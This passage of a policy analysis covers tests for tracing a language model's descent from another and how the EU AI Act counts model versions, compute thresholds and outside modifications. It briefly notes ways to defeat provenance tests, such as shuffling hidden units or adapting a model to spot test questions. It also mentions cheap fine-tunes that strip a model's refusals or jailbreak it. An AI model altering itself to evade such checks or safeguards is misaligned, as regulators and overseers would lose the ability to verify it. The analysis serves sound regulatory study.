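A regulator would need more than uploaders' own records to enforce a family rule against a company that conceals or denies its model's origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a statistical test that compares the weights of two models.

The test relies on the order of a network's hidden units, the small components that make up each layer. Swapping two units along with all their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged, so the order has no practical meaning. The random weights at the start of training determine which unit ends up where. Two models that began from separate random weights have no reason to have similar units in the same positions, but a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order. The test has five steps:

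1. Take the same layer from both models and write each hidden unit's weights as a row of numbers.
2. Measure how similar every row from one model is to every row from the other.
3. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Calculate how closely the positions of the paired units agree.
5. Work out how likely such close agreement would be if the models were independent. This probability is the p-value.

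Step 4 uses Spearman's rank correlation. If a layer has h units, and unit i in one model pairs with unit π(i) in the other, the correlation is:

r = 1 − 6 × Σ(i − π(i))² / (h(h² − 1))

Suppose a layer has five units, and all of them pair with their counterparts except units 3 and 4, which have swapped places. The squared differences in position sum to 1 + 1 = 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. With five units this could be luck, since even a perfect match would occur by chance once in 120 tries. Layers in large language models have thousands of units, so a strong correlation is almost impossible without a common origin.

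The p-value is exact as long as the training method for one of the two models treated all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. How the other model was trained makes no difference, so a developer can rely on a positive result without trusting the company it suspects. The regulator can set the rate of false accusations by choosing the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.001 would wrongly link one unrelated pair in 1,000. That rate is fine for a single dispute, but comparing one base with all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face would produce about 1,860 false matches, so such a search would need a much stricter cut-off.

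Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69 with extremely small p-values. One of the models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of its original training. Extended's figure is only slightly higher, at 44%, so the test would probably identify its descent too.

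They also applied the test to Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral whose origin was in question, and confirmed that it came from Llama 2-70B. The two models are therefore one family by descent. Outsiders could establish this because they had both sets of weights.

A company that wants to hide a model's parentage can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. The test also requires both models to have the same architecture. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that lines up the hidden units by their activity before comparing the models. Its results were close to zero for every related pair they tried, even after they had retrained whole layers from scratch. On 141 unrelated pairs, the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. It could also identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller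 Llama 3.2-3B. But its error rate is based on these experiments instead of a proof, so a company could challenge that rate in court.

Both versions detect a common origin, but they do not show which model came first. Chat and Extended would test as related because both come from Base, although neither comes from the other. That result is enough to put them in one family, but to add up a model's inherited compute, a regulator would also need the order of descent, from release dates or company records. The tests do not cover distillation, because Zhu and colleagues define a student with its own random starting weights as independent of its teacher. Mini would therefore test as unrelated to Reason.

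### Testing descent from the answers

Outsiders usually cannot get a closed model's weights, but they can send it prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends the same varied prompts to a suspected derivative and its possible parent and counts how often their outputs match. Unrelated models sometimes match by coincidence, so the researchers also compare the suspect with a set of unrelated control models. They conclude that the suspect is a derivative if its outputs match the possible parent's significantly more often than they match those of the best-matching control. A poor choice of controls could make ordinary similarity look like descent. A model trained on another model's outputs might also look like its descendant, so this kind of test could link Mini to Reason where a comparison of weights would not.

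*Stemma* (2026) describes a more recent method that needs only text replies from the suspect model. To construct the test questions, the examiner also needs the source model's scores for each possible next token. Firm A could provide these for Base, and a regulator could then question Extended through Firm D's public service. The method assumes that the suspect's provider has not adapted the model or its interface to recognise the questions and change its replies. This assumption is reasonable for a careless company, but much less so for one deliberately hiding its base.

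*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests of descent based on the original developer's training data and the order in which the model saw it. A developer who does not want to publish the data could disclose only part of this record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The tests require either a large amount of text from the suspect model or the retraining of several language models. That effort is easier to justify in a dispute over one commercial model than in routine checks of thousands of derivatives.

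## When the EU treats a developer's own versions as one model

The European Commission treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as a single model. The number of models a company has to document under EU law therefore depends on how many of these runs it has carried out, however many products it sells. The Commission settled on this approach in July 2025, about three months after proposing a quite different one.

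### What the 10^25 threshold does

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the AI Act's two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers generally have to write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

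Under the Act, systemic risk depends on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses this threshold or the provider learns that it will, which can be before training begins.

A provider can contest the presumption, for instance with benchmark results showing that its model is well behind the leaders. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, and the duties continue while it considers the case. It expects the capability standard to rise as the leading models improve, so a model just above 10^25 FLOP should gradually become easier to exempt. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

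All of this applies to "a model". If Reason is a new model, Firm A has to notify the Commission about it and assess it separately. If Reason is only a new version of Base, Firm A has to update its existing work.

### The April 2025 draft: distinct models and versions

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. In April 2025, its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed to separate "distinct models" from "model versions". A developer would create a distinct model with each new large pre-training run. It could also create one by modifying its own model heavily enough, as measured by two proposed compute thresholds.

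For the general duties, the limit was a third of the draft's 10^22 FLOP threshold for a general-purpose model, or about 3×10^21 FLOP. For the systemic-risk duties, the modification had to change systemic risk significantly, and the AI Office would presume such a change when the modification used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3×10^24 FLOP. Anything else built on the same pre-training run counted as a version of the same model.

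Firm A's models come out very differently under the draft and the final guidelines:

| Model | Compute added (FLOP) | Draft, general duties | Draft, systemic-risk duties | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9×10^25 | distinct model | distinct model | one model with Chat, Chat 1.1 and Reason |
| Chat | 10^24 | distinct model | version of Base | same model as Base |
| Chat 1.1 | 10^23 | distinct model | version of Base | same model as Base |
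| Reason | 2×10^25 | distinct model | distinct model | same model as Base |
| Mini | 6×10^24, including data generation | distinct model | below 10^25, so not presumed to have systemic risk | probably a separate model, below 10^25 |

Under the draft, Firm A would have needed five sets of documents. It would also have had two systemic-risk models, Base and Reason. Chat and Chat 1.1 would have counted as versions of Base under the systemic-risk rules, although Chat would have been a separate model under the documentation rules.

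The lower limit was very low for a large model. Base took about 30,000 times as much compute, and even Chat 1.1, a minor update, exceeded the limit more than thirtyfold. Because the limit was a fixed number of operations, it also allowed larger models less additional training. By the 6PD formula, a developer could train a model with one billion parameters on another 500 billion tokens before reaching the limit, but could train a model with 100 billion parameters on only another 5 billion. The final guidelines raised the general-purpose threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, but Chat 1.1 would still have counted as a distinct model if the limit had been a third of the new threshold.

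The higher limit, by contrast, could miss large gains in capability. The training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 would have made R1 a distinct model for documentation, but it used at most about a thirtieth of the compute at which the AI Office would have presumed a change in systemic risk. A much larger model could therefore have improved as much in mathematics and programming and still have counted as a new version of the same model. The AI Office warned that this part of its paper was especially likely to change.

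### The final rule: one pre-training run, one model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dropped both limits for a developer's own modifications. A model's "lifecycle" begins with the large pre-training run, and anything the provider then develops from that run, or has someone else develop on its behalf, is part of the same model, both before and after release. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, also identifies the treatment of a developer's own modifications as a feature of the draft.

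The guidelines define a large pre-training run as the foundational run that uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning may follow. The definition sets no minimum amount of compute.

"For now", the European Commission treats all of a provider's versions from one large pre-training run as the same model, according to an FAQ on its AI Act Service Desk website (version online in April 2026). Developers constantly make small changes to models already on sale, and sometimes do much more post-training and sell the result under a new name. The Commission found it hard to say which changes should create a new model while understanding of the technology was still developing, so it chose this rule to give companies legal certainty.

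Treating a developer's own versions as one model is a reasonable response to the weaknesses of fixed compute limits. It also prevents a provider from changing its duties by renaming a model. But the provider still has to decide later whether a new version has changed enough to call for new work.

The two texts differ less in the duties themselves than in how often a developer has to start afresh:

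| Duty | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and information for downstream firms | a separate set for each distinct model, updated for each new version | one set for each model, kept up to date throughout its lifecycle |
| Copyright policy | one policy can cover all models | the same, applied throughout each model's lifecycle |
| Public summary of training data | one for each distinct model, updated as appropriate | one for each model; an official template specifies when to update it |
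| Systemic-risk assessment | separate for each distinct model, at suitable milestones | continuous for each model, with fuller reviews at intervals and before key decisions |
| Organisational measures to manage systemic risk | can be developed once for all models | the provider must apply them throughout each model's lifecycle, but may be able to reuse some |

Firm A now needs one set of documents for Base, Chat, Chat 1.1 and Reason, and probably another for Mini. Going from five sets to two saves less work than it might seem. A company that builds a product on Chat needs information about Chat, and Reason may behave quite differently, so a useful document would still have to describe the versions separately. But Firm A would not have to repeat what they share, such as the pre-training data.

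Merging the models removes a clear trigger for a new systemic-risk assessment. The draft would have required a separate assessment of Reason because of the compute Firm A added. Under the final guidelines, Firm A instead covers Reason as part of its continuous duty to assess Base. How much new work this involves depends largely on the EU's Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that providers can use to show compliance.

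A new version can have more definite consequences if the Commission has exempted a model above 10^25 FLOP because it is not among the most advanced. If the provider's further training substantially changes the facts behind that decision, for example by greatly improving the model's reasoning, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can withdraw the exemption.

### The uncertain position of Mini

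Mini's own pre-training run used 40 times the Commission's compute figure for a general-purpose model, which suggests that Mini is a separate model. But Mini also learned from Reason's outputs, and the guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If training on Reason's outputs counts as development "downstream" of Base's pre-training, Mini is part of the same model as Base.

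The first reading seems stronger, because the FAQ describes versions of one model as descended from the same large pre-training run, and most people would not describe Mini that way. On this reading, Firm A has only the general duties for Mini, unless the Commission designates Mini as a systemic-risk model or Mini has the capabilities of the most advanced models. On the second reading, Mini is part of a systemic-risk model even though its own compute total is low.

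If a developer merges two models from separate pre-training runs by combining their weights, the resulting model descends from both. The guidelines specify how to count its compute, but not which lifecycle it belongs to.

### Tension with "fine-tuned into new models"

Recital 97, part of the AI Act's introductory text, states that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". It does not distinguish between modifications by the original developer and modifications by anyone else. The AI Office quoted this passage in the draft when explaining how a developer's own modifications could create distinct models. In the final guidelines, the Commission discusses it only in connection with modifications by other firms.

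A recital helps to interpret a law but does not impose duties by itself, and this one uses the word "may". The Commission can therefore argue that fine-tuning sometimes produces a new model without accepting that it does so when the original developer does the fine-tuning. It's hard to find a technical reason for this distinction, though, because the same training on the same base model produces the same weights regardless of who does it.

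Firm D trained Extended by adding 44% to Base's compute, more than the one-third at which the Commission normally makes an outside firm responsible for a modified model. If Firm A had done the same training, Extended would probably have counted as another version of Base. The guidelines set no upper limit on how much compute a developer can add. If Moonshot had done the training that Cursor added to Kimi for Composer 2.5, the result would apparently have counted as the same model as Kimi under EU law, even though most of the compute was new.

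The guidelines call a large pre-training run "foundational", which suggests a run that creates a model from scratch, and they put all later development from such a run in the same lifecycle. Their definition still leaves some room to argue that continued training on this scale is itself a large pre-training run, since it can use a large amount of data and build general capabilities.

A better legal reason to distinguish between the two firms is that Firm A already has duties for Base, which it must keep performing as the model changes, while Firm D has none until the law makes it a provider. Treating Extended as a new model fills a gap in responsibility that does not exist for Reason. This justifies the distinction for risk assessment, provided that Firm A does reassess Reason. It is less convincing for public transparency, because outsiders may not know that a product with a new name is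 legally an old model. The Commission acknowledges that finding out may require unpublished details of the training process.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. However, only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer that follows them is therefore unlikely to face a fine for treating its versions as one model.

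### Which compute counts towards 10^25

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, a provider counts only operations that directly contribute to updating its weights. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, the provider counts cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

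The compute for generating synthetic training data counts if the data is not publicly accessible, even if the developer discards much of it. If a model generates 100 examples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

Besides the teacher's training and exploratory research, a provider can leave out:

- the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to distinguish from other public data;
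- tests that do not improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
- calculations repeated only to save memory.

These choices could easily decide whether a distilled model is above the threshold. If Firm A published the private data it generated for Mini, Mini's cumulative total would fall from 6×10^24 to 4×10^24 FLOP, although the model would be the same. If the training of Reason counted as well, the total would be about 1.17×10^26 FLOP.

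The total would also be about 1.17×10^26 if Firm A had started Mini from Reason's weights, because the guidelines require a provider to count the compute used to train any existing weights it builds into a model. Reusing a large model's weights therefore gives a total almost twenty times that of training a small model from scratch on the large model's outputs, although both methods transfer ability from the large model to the small one. The main safeguard is the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold, but it depends on someone noticing how capable the small model is.

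### Crossing the threshold after release

Because the EU treats all versions as one model, a developer can acquire systemic-risk duties for a model long after releasing it. Suppose a developer uses 8×10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 5×10^23 to turn the model into a chat assistant, for a total of 8.5×10^24, which is below the threshold. A year later, the developer plans to add 2×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which would bring the total to 1.05×10^25. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

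The AI Act describes cumulative compute as training that improves a model "prior to deployment", which could suggest that the count stops at the first release. The Commission takes a wider view and expects providers below 10^25 FLOP to monitor their actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

The AI Office's draft guidelines had developers estimate only pre-training compute before the run started, because they might not yet know how much post-training would follow. Under the final guidelines, they should estimate the cumulative total at that point. This change matters more as companies use more post-training compute for reasoning. If a developer plans a pre-training run of 9.5×10^24 FLOP, post-training equal to just 6% of that would bring the total over the threshold.

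The guidelines are less clear about earlier versions. If the chat assistant and the later reasoning model are one model, the classification seems to cover both, although the assistant on its own never exceeded 10^25 FLOP. A sensible provider would focus its risk assessment on the stronger version, and the guidelines allow this because they call for proportionate measures.

They also give no rule for branches. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8×10^24 FLOP, then makes five assistants from it, using another 5×10^23 for each. Each assistant has a total of 8.5×10^24, but all the training totals 1.05×10^25. The broad definition of a model supports adding the branches together, but the rule that compute counts if it contributes to a model's capabilities supports counting them separately, because training one assistant does not improve another. Counting them separately fits the purpose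 of the threshold better, since no single assistant has the capability that 10^25 FLOP is meant to indicate.

### Old bases and the August 2027 deadline

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of models placed on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer can therefore use the later date for a version it releases in 2026 only if that version counts as the same model as one it placed on the market before 2 August 2025.

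The Commission's guidelines apply the transitional period to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle", and its FAQ confirms that the period may still cover a "release" happening now. The wording of the law fits this interpretation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that "placing on the market" means the first time a provider makes a model available in the EU. If all versions count as one model, this can happen only once.

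The compliance date depends on when the developer first sold any version of the model in the EU, not when it finished pre-training. Suppose Firm A first sold Chat in the EU in June 2025 and released Reason in November 2026. Reason would not have to comply until August 2027. If Firm A had finished training Base in June 2025 but had not sold any version before 2 August, the duties would apply to both products from the start.

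The result looks even odder for Mini. If Firm A released Mini in 2026 as a separate model, the general duties would apply to it immediately, while Firm A would have until August 2027 to comply for Reason, a stronger model with systemic risk. Firm A would gain time by arguing that Mini is part of the same model as Base, but Mini would then come under the systemic-risk duties from August 2027.

The transitional period makes sense for work done before the law applied. A provider may no longer have complete records of old training data, and the Commission does not require it to retrain an old model or make the model unlearn material where that is impossible or disproportionate. These reasons are much weaker for reinforcement learning a company does in 2026, when it knows the rules and can keep records. The rule also favours established companies, because a new competitor has no older base model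 with a transitional period it can use.

The EU is stricter about high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in recruitment. An older high-risk system comes under the Act if its provider significantly modifies it, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The transitional rule for models has no such condition. A similar condition could have given old versions extra time without giving it to a major new release. However, the Commission would then have had to define a significant modification, which it was trying to avoid.

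The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, mainly concerned other parts of the law and left the deadline for older models unchanged. According to an online guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months and did not roll back anything already in force. The Commission's FAQ from August 2026, after the amendment took effect, still gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for older models, so the advantage for new versions of those models is temporary.

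### Enforcement and access to training records

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office had mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expected these to intensify after August. The AI Office planned to use its formal powers where discussions were not enough.

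This cooperative approach requires companies to be open about how they trained their models. An official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including through the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, March 2026). A company's internal training records are the most direct evidence of whether a new product shares an older model's pre-training run. If a developer claims the August 2027 deadline for a 2026 release, the AI Office should ask for those records, because a product's name and release date don't show which pre-training run it came from.

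## When an outside firm's changes make it responsible for a model in the EU

Under the Commission's guidelines, Firm A can keep training Base indefinitely and still have only one model. If Firm D does the same training, it may become the provider of a new model, with its own duties. The AI Act does not specify when this happens. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues from recital 97 and the Act's definition of a provider that a firm may become a provider by placing a modified model on the market. This argument does not settle how large the modification must be, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines offer a test.

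### The one-third rule

In the European Commission's view, an outside firm that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This follows the EU's general guidance on products, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

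The Commission uses compute as a rough indicator of a significant change. An outside firm normally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Base took 9×10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is 3×10^25. Firm D used 4×10^25 to make Extended and is therefore its provider. The clinic supplier used 10^21 to turn Chat into Clinic, about one thirty-thousandth of the threshold, so it is not the provider of the Clinic model. It may still have duties as the provider of an AI system, which the Act regulates separately from the model inside it.

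The Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit in 2025 and called the rule primarily forward-looking. Cursor's Composer 2 has since far exceeded the limit. If Kimi K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, Cursor added three times as much compute as Moonshot had used to train Kimi K2.5, or nine times the limit. Cursor would therefore be the provider of Composer 2 if it placed the model on the EU market under its own name.

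Closer cases depend on how accurate the estimates are. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so Firm A's estimate for Base could be as high as 1.29×10^26 FLOP, which would raise the limit to 4.3×10^25 and leave Extended just below it. Regulators would struggle to check these estimates because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute or to detect developers who use fine-tuning or distillation to avoid a threshold.

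### Why the limit depends on the original model

The Commission chose a relative limit to treat large and small models equally. A fixed limit, like the one in the April 2025 draft, allows less extra data for a large model than for a small one. Under the relative limit, an outside firm can add about a third more data to a model of any size, for example 5 trillion tokens to one trained on 15 trillion.

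The Commission also expects a modification this large to involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. It cites no experiment or calculation that favours a third over, say, a fifth or a half.

An outside firm may not know how much compute the original model took. If it cannot be expected to know and cannot make an estimate, the Commission replaces the relative limit with a fixed one:

| Original model | Limit if its compute is known | Limit if its compute is unknown |
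|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model | a third of the original's compute | a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP |
| Other general-purpose model | a third of the original's compute | a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP |

The fixed limit is nearly always stricter than the relative one. Suppose an outside firm gave Chat the same training that Firm A used to make Reason, at 2×10^25 FLOP. If the firm knew Chat's training compute, it would stay below the relative limit, but if it didn't, it would use six times the fixed limit. For an ordinary model that took 9×10^24 FLOP to train, the fixed limit is 90 times lower than the relative one. Firms therefore have a good reason to find out how much compute the original model took. But an original developer that keeps this figure secret can leave other firms with duties they would not otherwise have.

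### What Firm D has to do

Recital 109 of the AI Act limits a modifier's duties to the modification, and the Commission applies this limit to the general duties. Firm D can add information about its changes to Firm A's technical documentation instead of starting again. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it used itself. If Firm D is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the obligations as manageable, which seems fair for an ordinary model.

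The systemic-risk duties are much heavier. When an outside firm becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk. Firm D must notify the Commission once it knows its modification will exceed the limit, and explain how it estimated the compute. It then has the same duties for Extended as Firm A has for Base.

The Commission's reading makes more practical sense than using recital 109 to limit these duties too, because Firm D cannot test the last 4×10^25 FLOP of training separately from the rest of the model. Firm D could still argue for that limit, since the recital refers to providers' obligations in general, but the recital's only example is documentation.

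Some of this work will repeat Firm A's. Extended probably keeps many of Base's abilities, so the two firms will run similar evaluations. Firm D could save effort by starting from Firm A's results, but it is not clearly entitled to the full risk assessment, because Firm A's duty to inform downstream firms mainly concerns those that build its model into products. Incident reports should overlap much less, because the firms have different users.

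How much Firm D's security work repeats Firm A's depends on how Firm D obtained Base. If Firm A published the weights, securing Extended protects only what Firm D added. If Firm A licensed them privately, Firm D holds a second copy that someone could steal, so its security matters as much as Firm A's.

The AI Office has started checking providers' compliance. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The Office also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers.

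### A gap just below the 10^25 threshold

The one-third rule can leave a model above 10^25 FLOP with no one who clearly has systemic-risk duties for it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and an outside firm adds 2.5×10^24. The total is 1.05×10^25, enough to presume systemic risk. But the outside firm added less than a third of the original compute, so the rule does not make it a provider, and the original developer did not make the change. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

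The Commission could reply that crossing 10^25 is itself a significant change in systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative. That reading would be reasonable, but the guidelines do not state it explicitly. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis, identifies fine-tuning along the value chain as one of several areas where the scope of the rules may create loopholes.

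### Why the same change counts only when an outsider makes it

Firm A's existing duties for Base explain part of the difference. Firm A can also plan for its own training, but the Commission says an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification by an outside firm, here Firm D, will change systemic risk.

This is a good reason to give Firm D duties of its own. But it also suggests that Firm A should foresee what outsiders could do with less than a third of Base's compute, which is a lot to foresee if Base's weights are public. A third of Base's compute is 3×10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold at which a model trained from scratch is presumed to have systemic risk.

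Because the rule depends partly on who is acting for whom, firms will want clear contracts. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that original providers restrict modifications and require compensation if a customer's breach leads to a fine. Contracts could also state that a customer who releases a modified model under its own name becomes the provider. Such a clause can clarify what the parties expect, but it probably cannot make the clinic supplier a provider if its changes are insignificant under the Act.

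Orrick warns that extra contract terms could conflict with the Act's exemptions for open-source models, which require a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission, however, allows proportionate safety restrictions in such a licence. The conflict does not arise for Base, because systemic-risk models are not eligible for these exemptions.

### A 15% limit and an adjustment for reused models

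Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a lower limit of 15% and explain how they derived it. They use a scaling law in which a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls as training compute C rises:

loss ∝ C^(−0.15)

They estimate that loss varies randomly by about 1%, so it must fall by about 2% for them to be 95% confident that extra training has improved a model. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. By the same formula, the Commission's one-third threshold corresponds to a 4.2% fall in loss, and Extended's 44% to a 5.4% fall.

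The calculation shows when a general improvement becomes detectable, which is not necessarily when it becomes dangerous. It is also based on pre-training, so it may be a poor guide to reinforcement learning or to fine-tuning for a narrow skill.

The Commission uses its limit to decide whether an outside firm has become a provider, while Pistillo and Villalobos use the 15% limit to decide whether fine-tuning should count towards the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a US executive order that is no longer in force. They do not distinguish between the original developer and outsiders, so both Reason and Extended would exceed the threshold. Chat would not, because its fine-tuning added only about 1%.

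They also want thresholds to account for model reuse, including distillation. They estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to about ten, and suggest lowering the threshold for such models by the same factor. The EU threshold for a distilled model would then be 10^24 FLOP, and Mini, at 6×10^24, would exceed it. They also suggest regulating any student model whose teacher is above the threshold, which would cover Mini too because its teacher, Reason, is above it.

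A tenfold saving is probably too high to assume in general. One of their examples, the small language model Orca, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, but that does not show it was equally capable. In a more direct comparison that they plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than other models for the same performance, a saving of 2.5 times. Even that would lower the EU threshold to 4×10^24 FLOP, which is below Mini's total.

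An adjustment of this kind would cover a case the one-third rule misses, in which an outside firm trains a new model on Reason's outputs. However much ability the firm transfers this way, it has not modified Reason. It is the provider of its own new model, and the compute used to build Reason does not count towards that model's total. It would be difficult to decide how much of a model's training data must come from another model before the lower threshold applies.

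### Direct rules or duties on the original developer

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares direct rules for firms that modify models with duties on the original developer. It also considers relying on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm caused by carelessness.

Rules for firms that modify models let a regulator act against the firm that made a dangerous change, but they could burden thousands of small firms that know little about the underlying model. Placing duties on the original developer instead keeps the number of regulated firms small. The developer might have to test likely modifications, vet customers and leave a safety margin for changes that outsiders could make. But it cannot predict every modification, and might respond by banning useful ones. If the law covered only the original developer,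 the developer could also move prohibited fine-tuning to a subsidiary. The EU partly avoids this by treating work done on the provider's behalf as the provider's own.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer, then adding direct rules if modified models still cause enough harm. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models, though they note that it is hard to prove a modification caused the harm.

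If direct rules become necessary, they suggest a test with three questions:

1. Is the original model already regulated? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier knowingly or intentionally change the model's safeguards in a significant way? If so, it has duties.
3. If not, did it have another reason to believe that the change could create unacceptable risk? If so, it also has duties.

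Reasons under the third question could include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement on tasks in high-risk fields or heavy use of compute. The paper mentions 10% of the threshold for regulating the original model as a possible figure for heavy use. In the EU that would be 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the amount at which Firm D becomes a provider. A firm with duties would register with the regulator and show either that its changes did not raise risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk.

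The proposals give different results for the same outside modifications:

| Outside modification | Compute added, relative to the original | EU guidelines | 15% proposal, with a 10^26 threshold | Williams and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | about 0.001% | supplier is not a provider | below the threshold | no duties, unless the supplier knows of weakened safeguards or another serious risk |
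| The training that made Reason, if an outsider did it | 22% | not a provider, if it knows Chat's compute | above the threshold | probably has duties |
| Extended | 44% | Firm D is a provider | above the threshold | probably has duties |

### Chains of small modifications

Suppose three firms modify Base in turn, each adding 2.9×10^25 FLOP. Each uses less than a third of Base's training compute, so none becomes a provider under the EU's indicator. Yet the final model has been trained with almost twice as much compute as Base. If the "original model" means the one each firm started from, the limit also rises, from 3×10^25 FLOP for the first firm to 4.9×10^25 for the third. The guidelines do not specify which model counts as the original, or whether to add up one firm's successive modifications.

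Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the base model's compute "in one instance or in the aggregate". The first of the three firms would already take the total above 10^26 FLOP. Adding up modifications closes the gap, but it can put the burden on a firm that did very little. If each firm in a chain added 0.4%, the 38th would take the total past 15%. Some chains of derived models on Hugging Face are about that long, and documentation tends to get shorter from one model to the next, so the firm might not know it had passed the threshold.

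The test from Williams and colleagues does not add up earlier changes. With registration, the regulator would at least know which model each registered firm started from and what it changed. A sensible compromise would be to count all earlier training when assessing the model, but give the duties to a firm that modifies it only if that firm's own contribution was substantial.

### Small changes with large effects

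A compute limit is least useful for modifications that use little compute. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a model after its main training. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Other techniques, such as better prompts or software that lets a model act as an agent, can work without further training.

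A threshold of a third of the original model's training compute, or even 15%, would not cover a reasoning upgrade that used as little compute as DeepSeek-R1's, or a narrow fine-tune that causes emergent misalignment. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions to their rule, including a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1–1% of the original compute.

The EU's underlying test is broader than its compute indicator. If a firm used little compute to remove a model's refusals, the Commission could still argue that this significantly changed systemic risk and made the firm a provider. But the guidelines contain no example of a modification below the indicator that would do so. The Commission does explicitly allow exceptions in both directions to the 10^23 FLOP figure that indicates a general-purpose model. A similar statement about modifications would give firms fairer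 warning.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test for substantial modifications that considers the type of change as well as the compute used. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, the test treats reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback and jailbreaking (bypassing a model's safeguards) as substantial, but not system prompts or minor fine-tuning. It would cover low-compute attacks on safeguards, but it could also cover a small firm's harmless feedback training.

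Williams and colleagues' question about safeguards is better targeted because it concerns what the firm knowingly did. But it would not cover a firm that accidentally damaged a model's behaviour and never noticed. Requiring the original developer to supply suitable tests would probably help more with that problem than classifying every small modifier as a provider.

### Fine-tuning through the original developer's service

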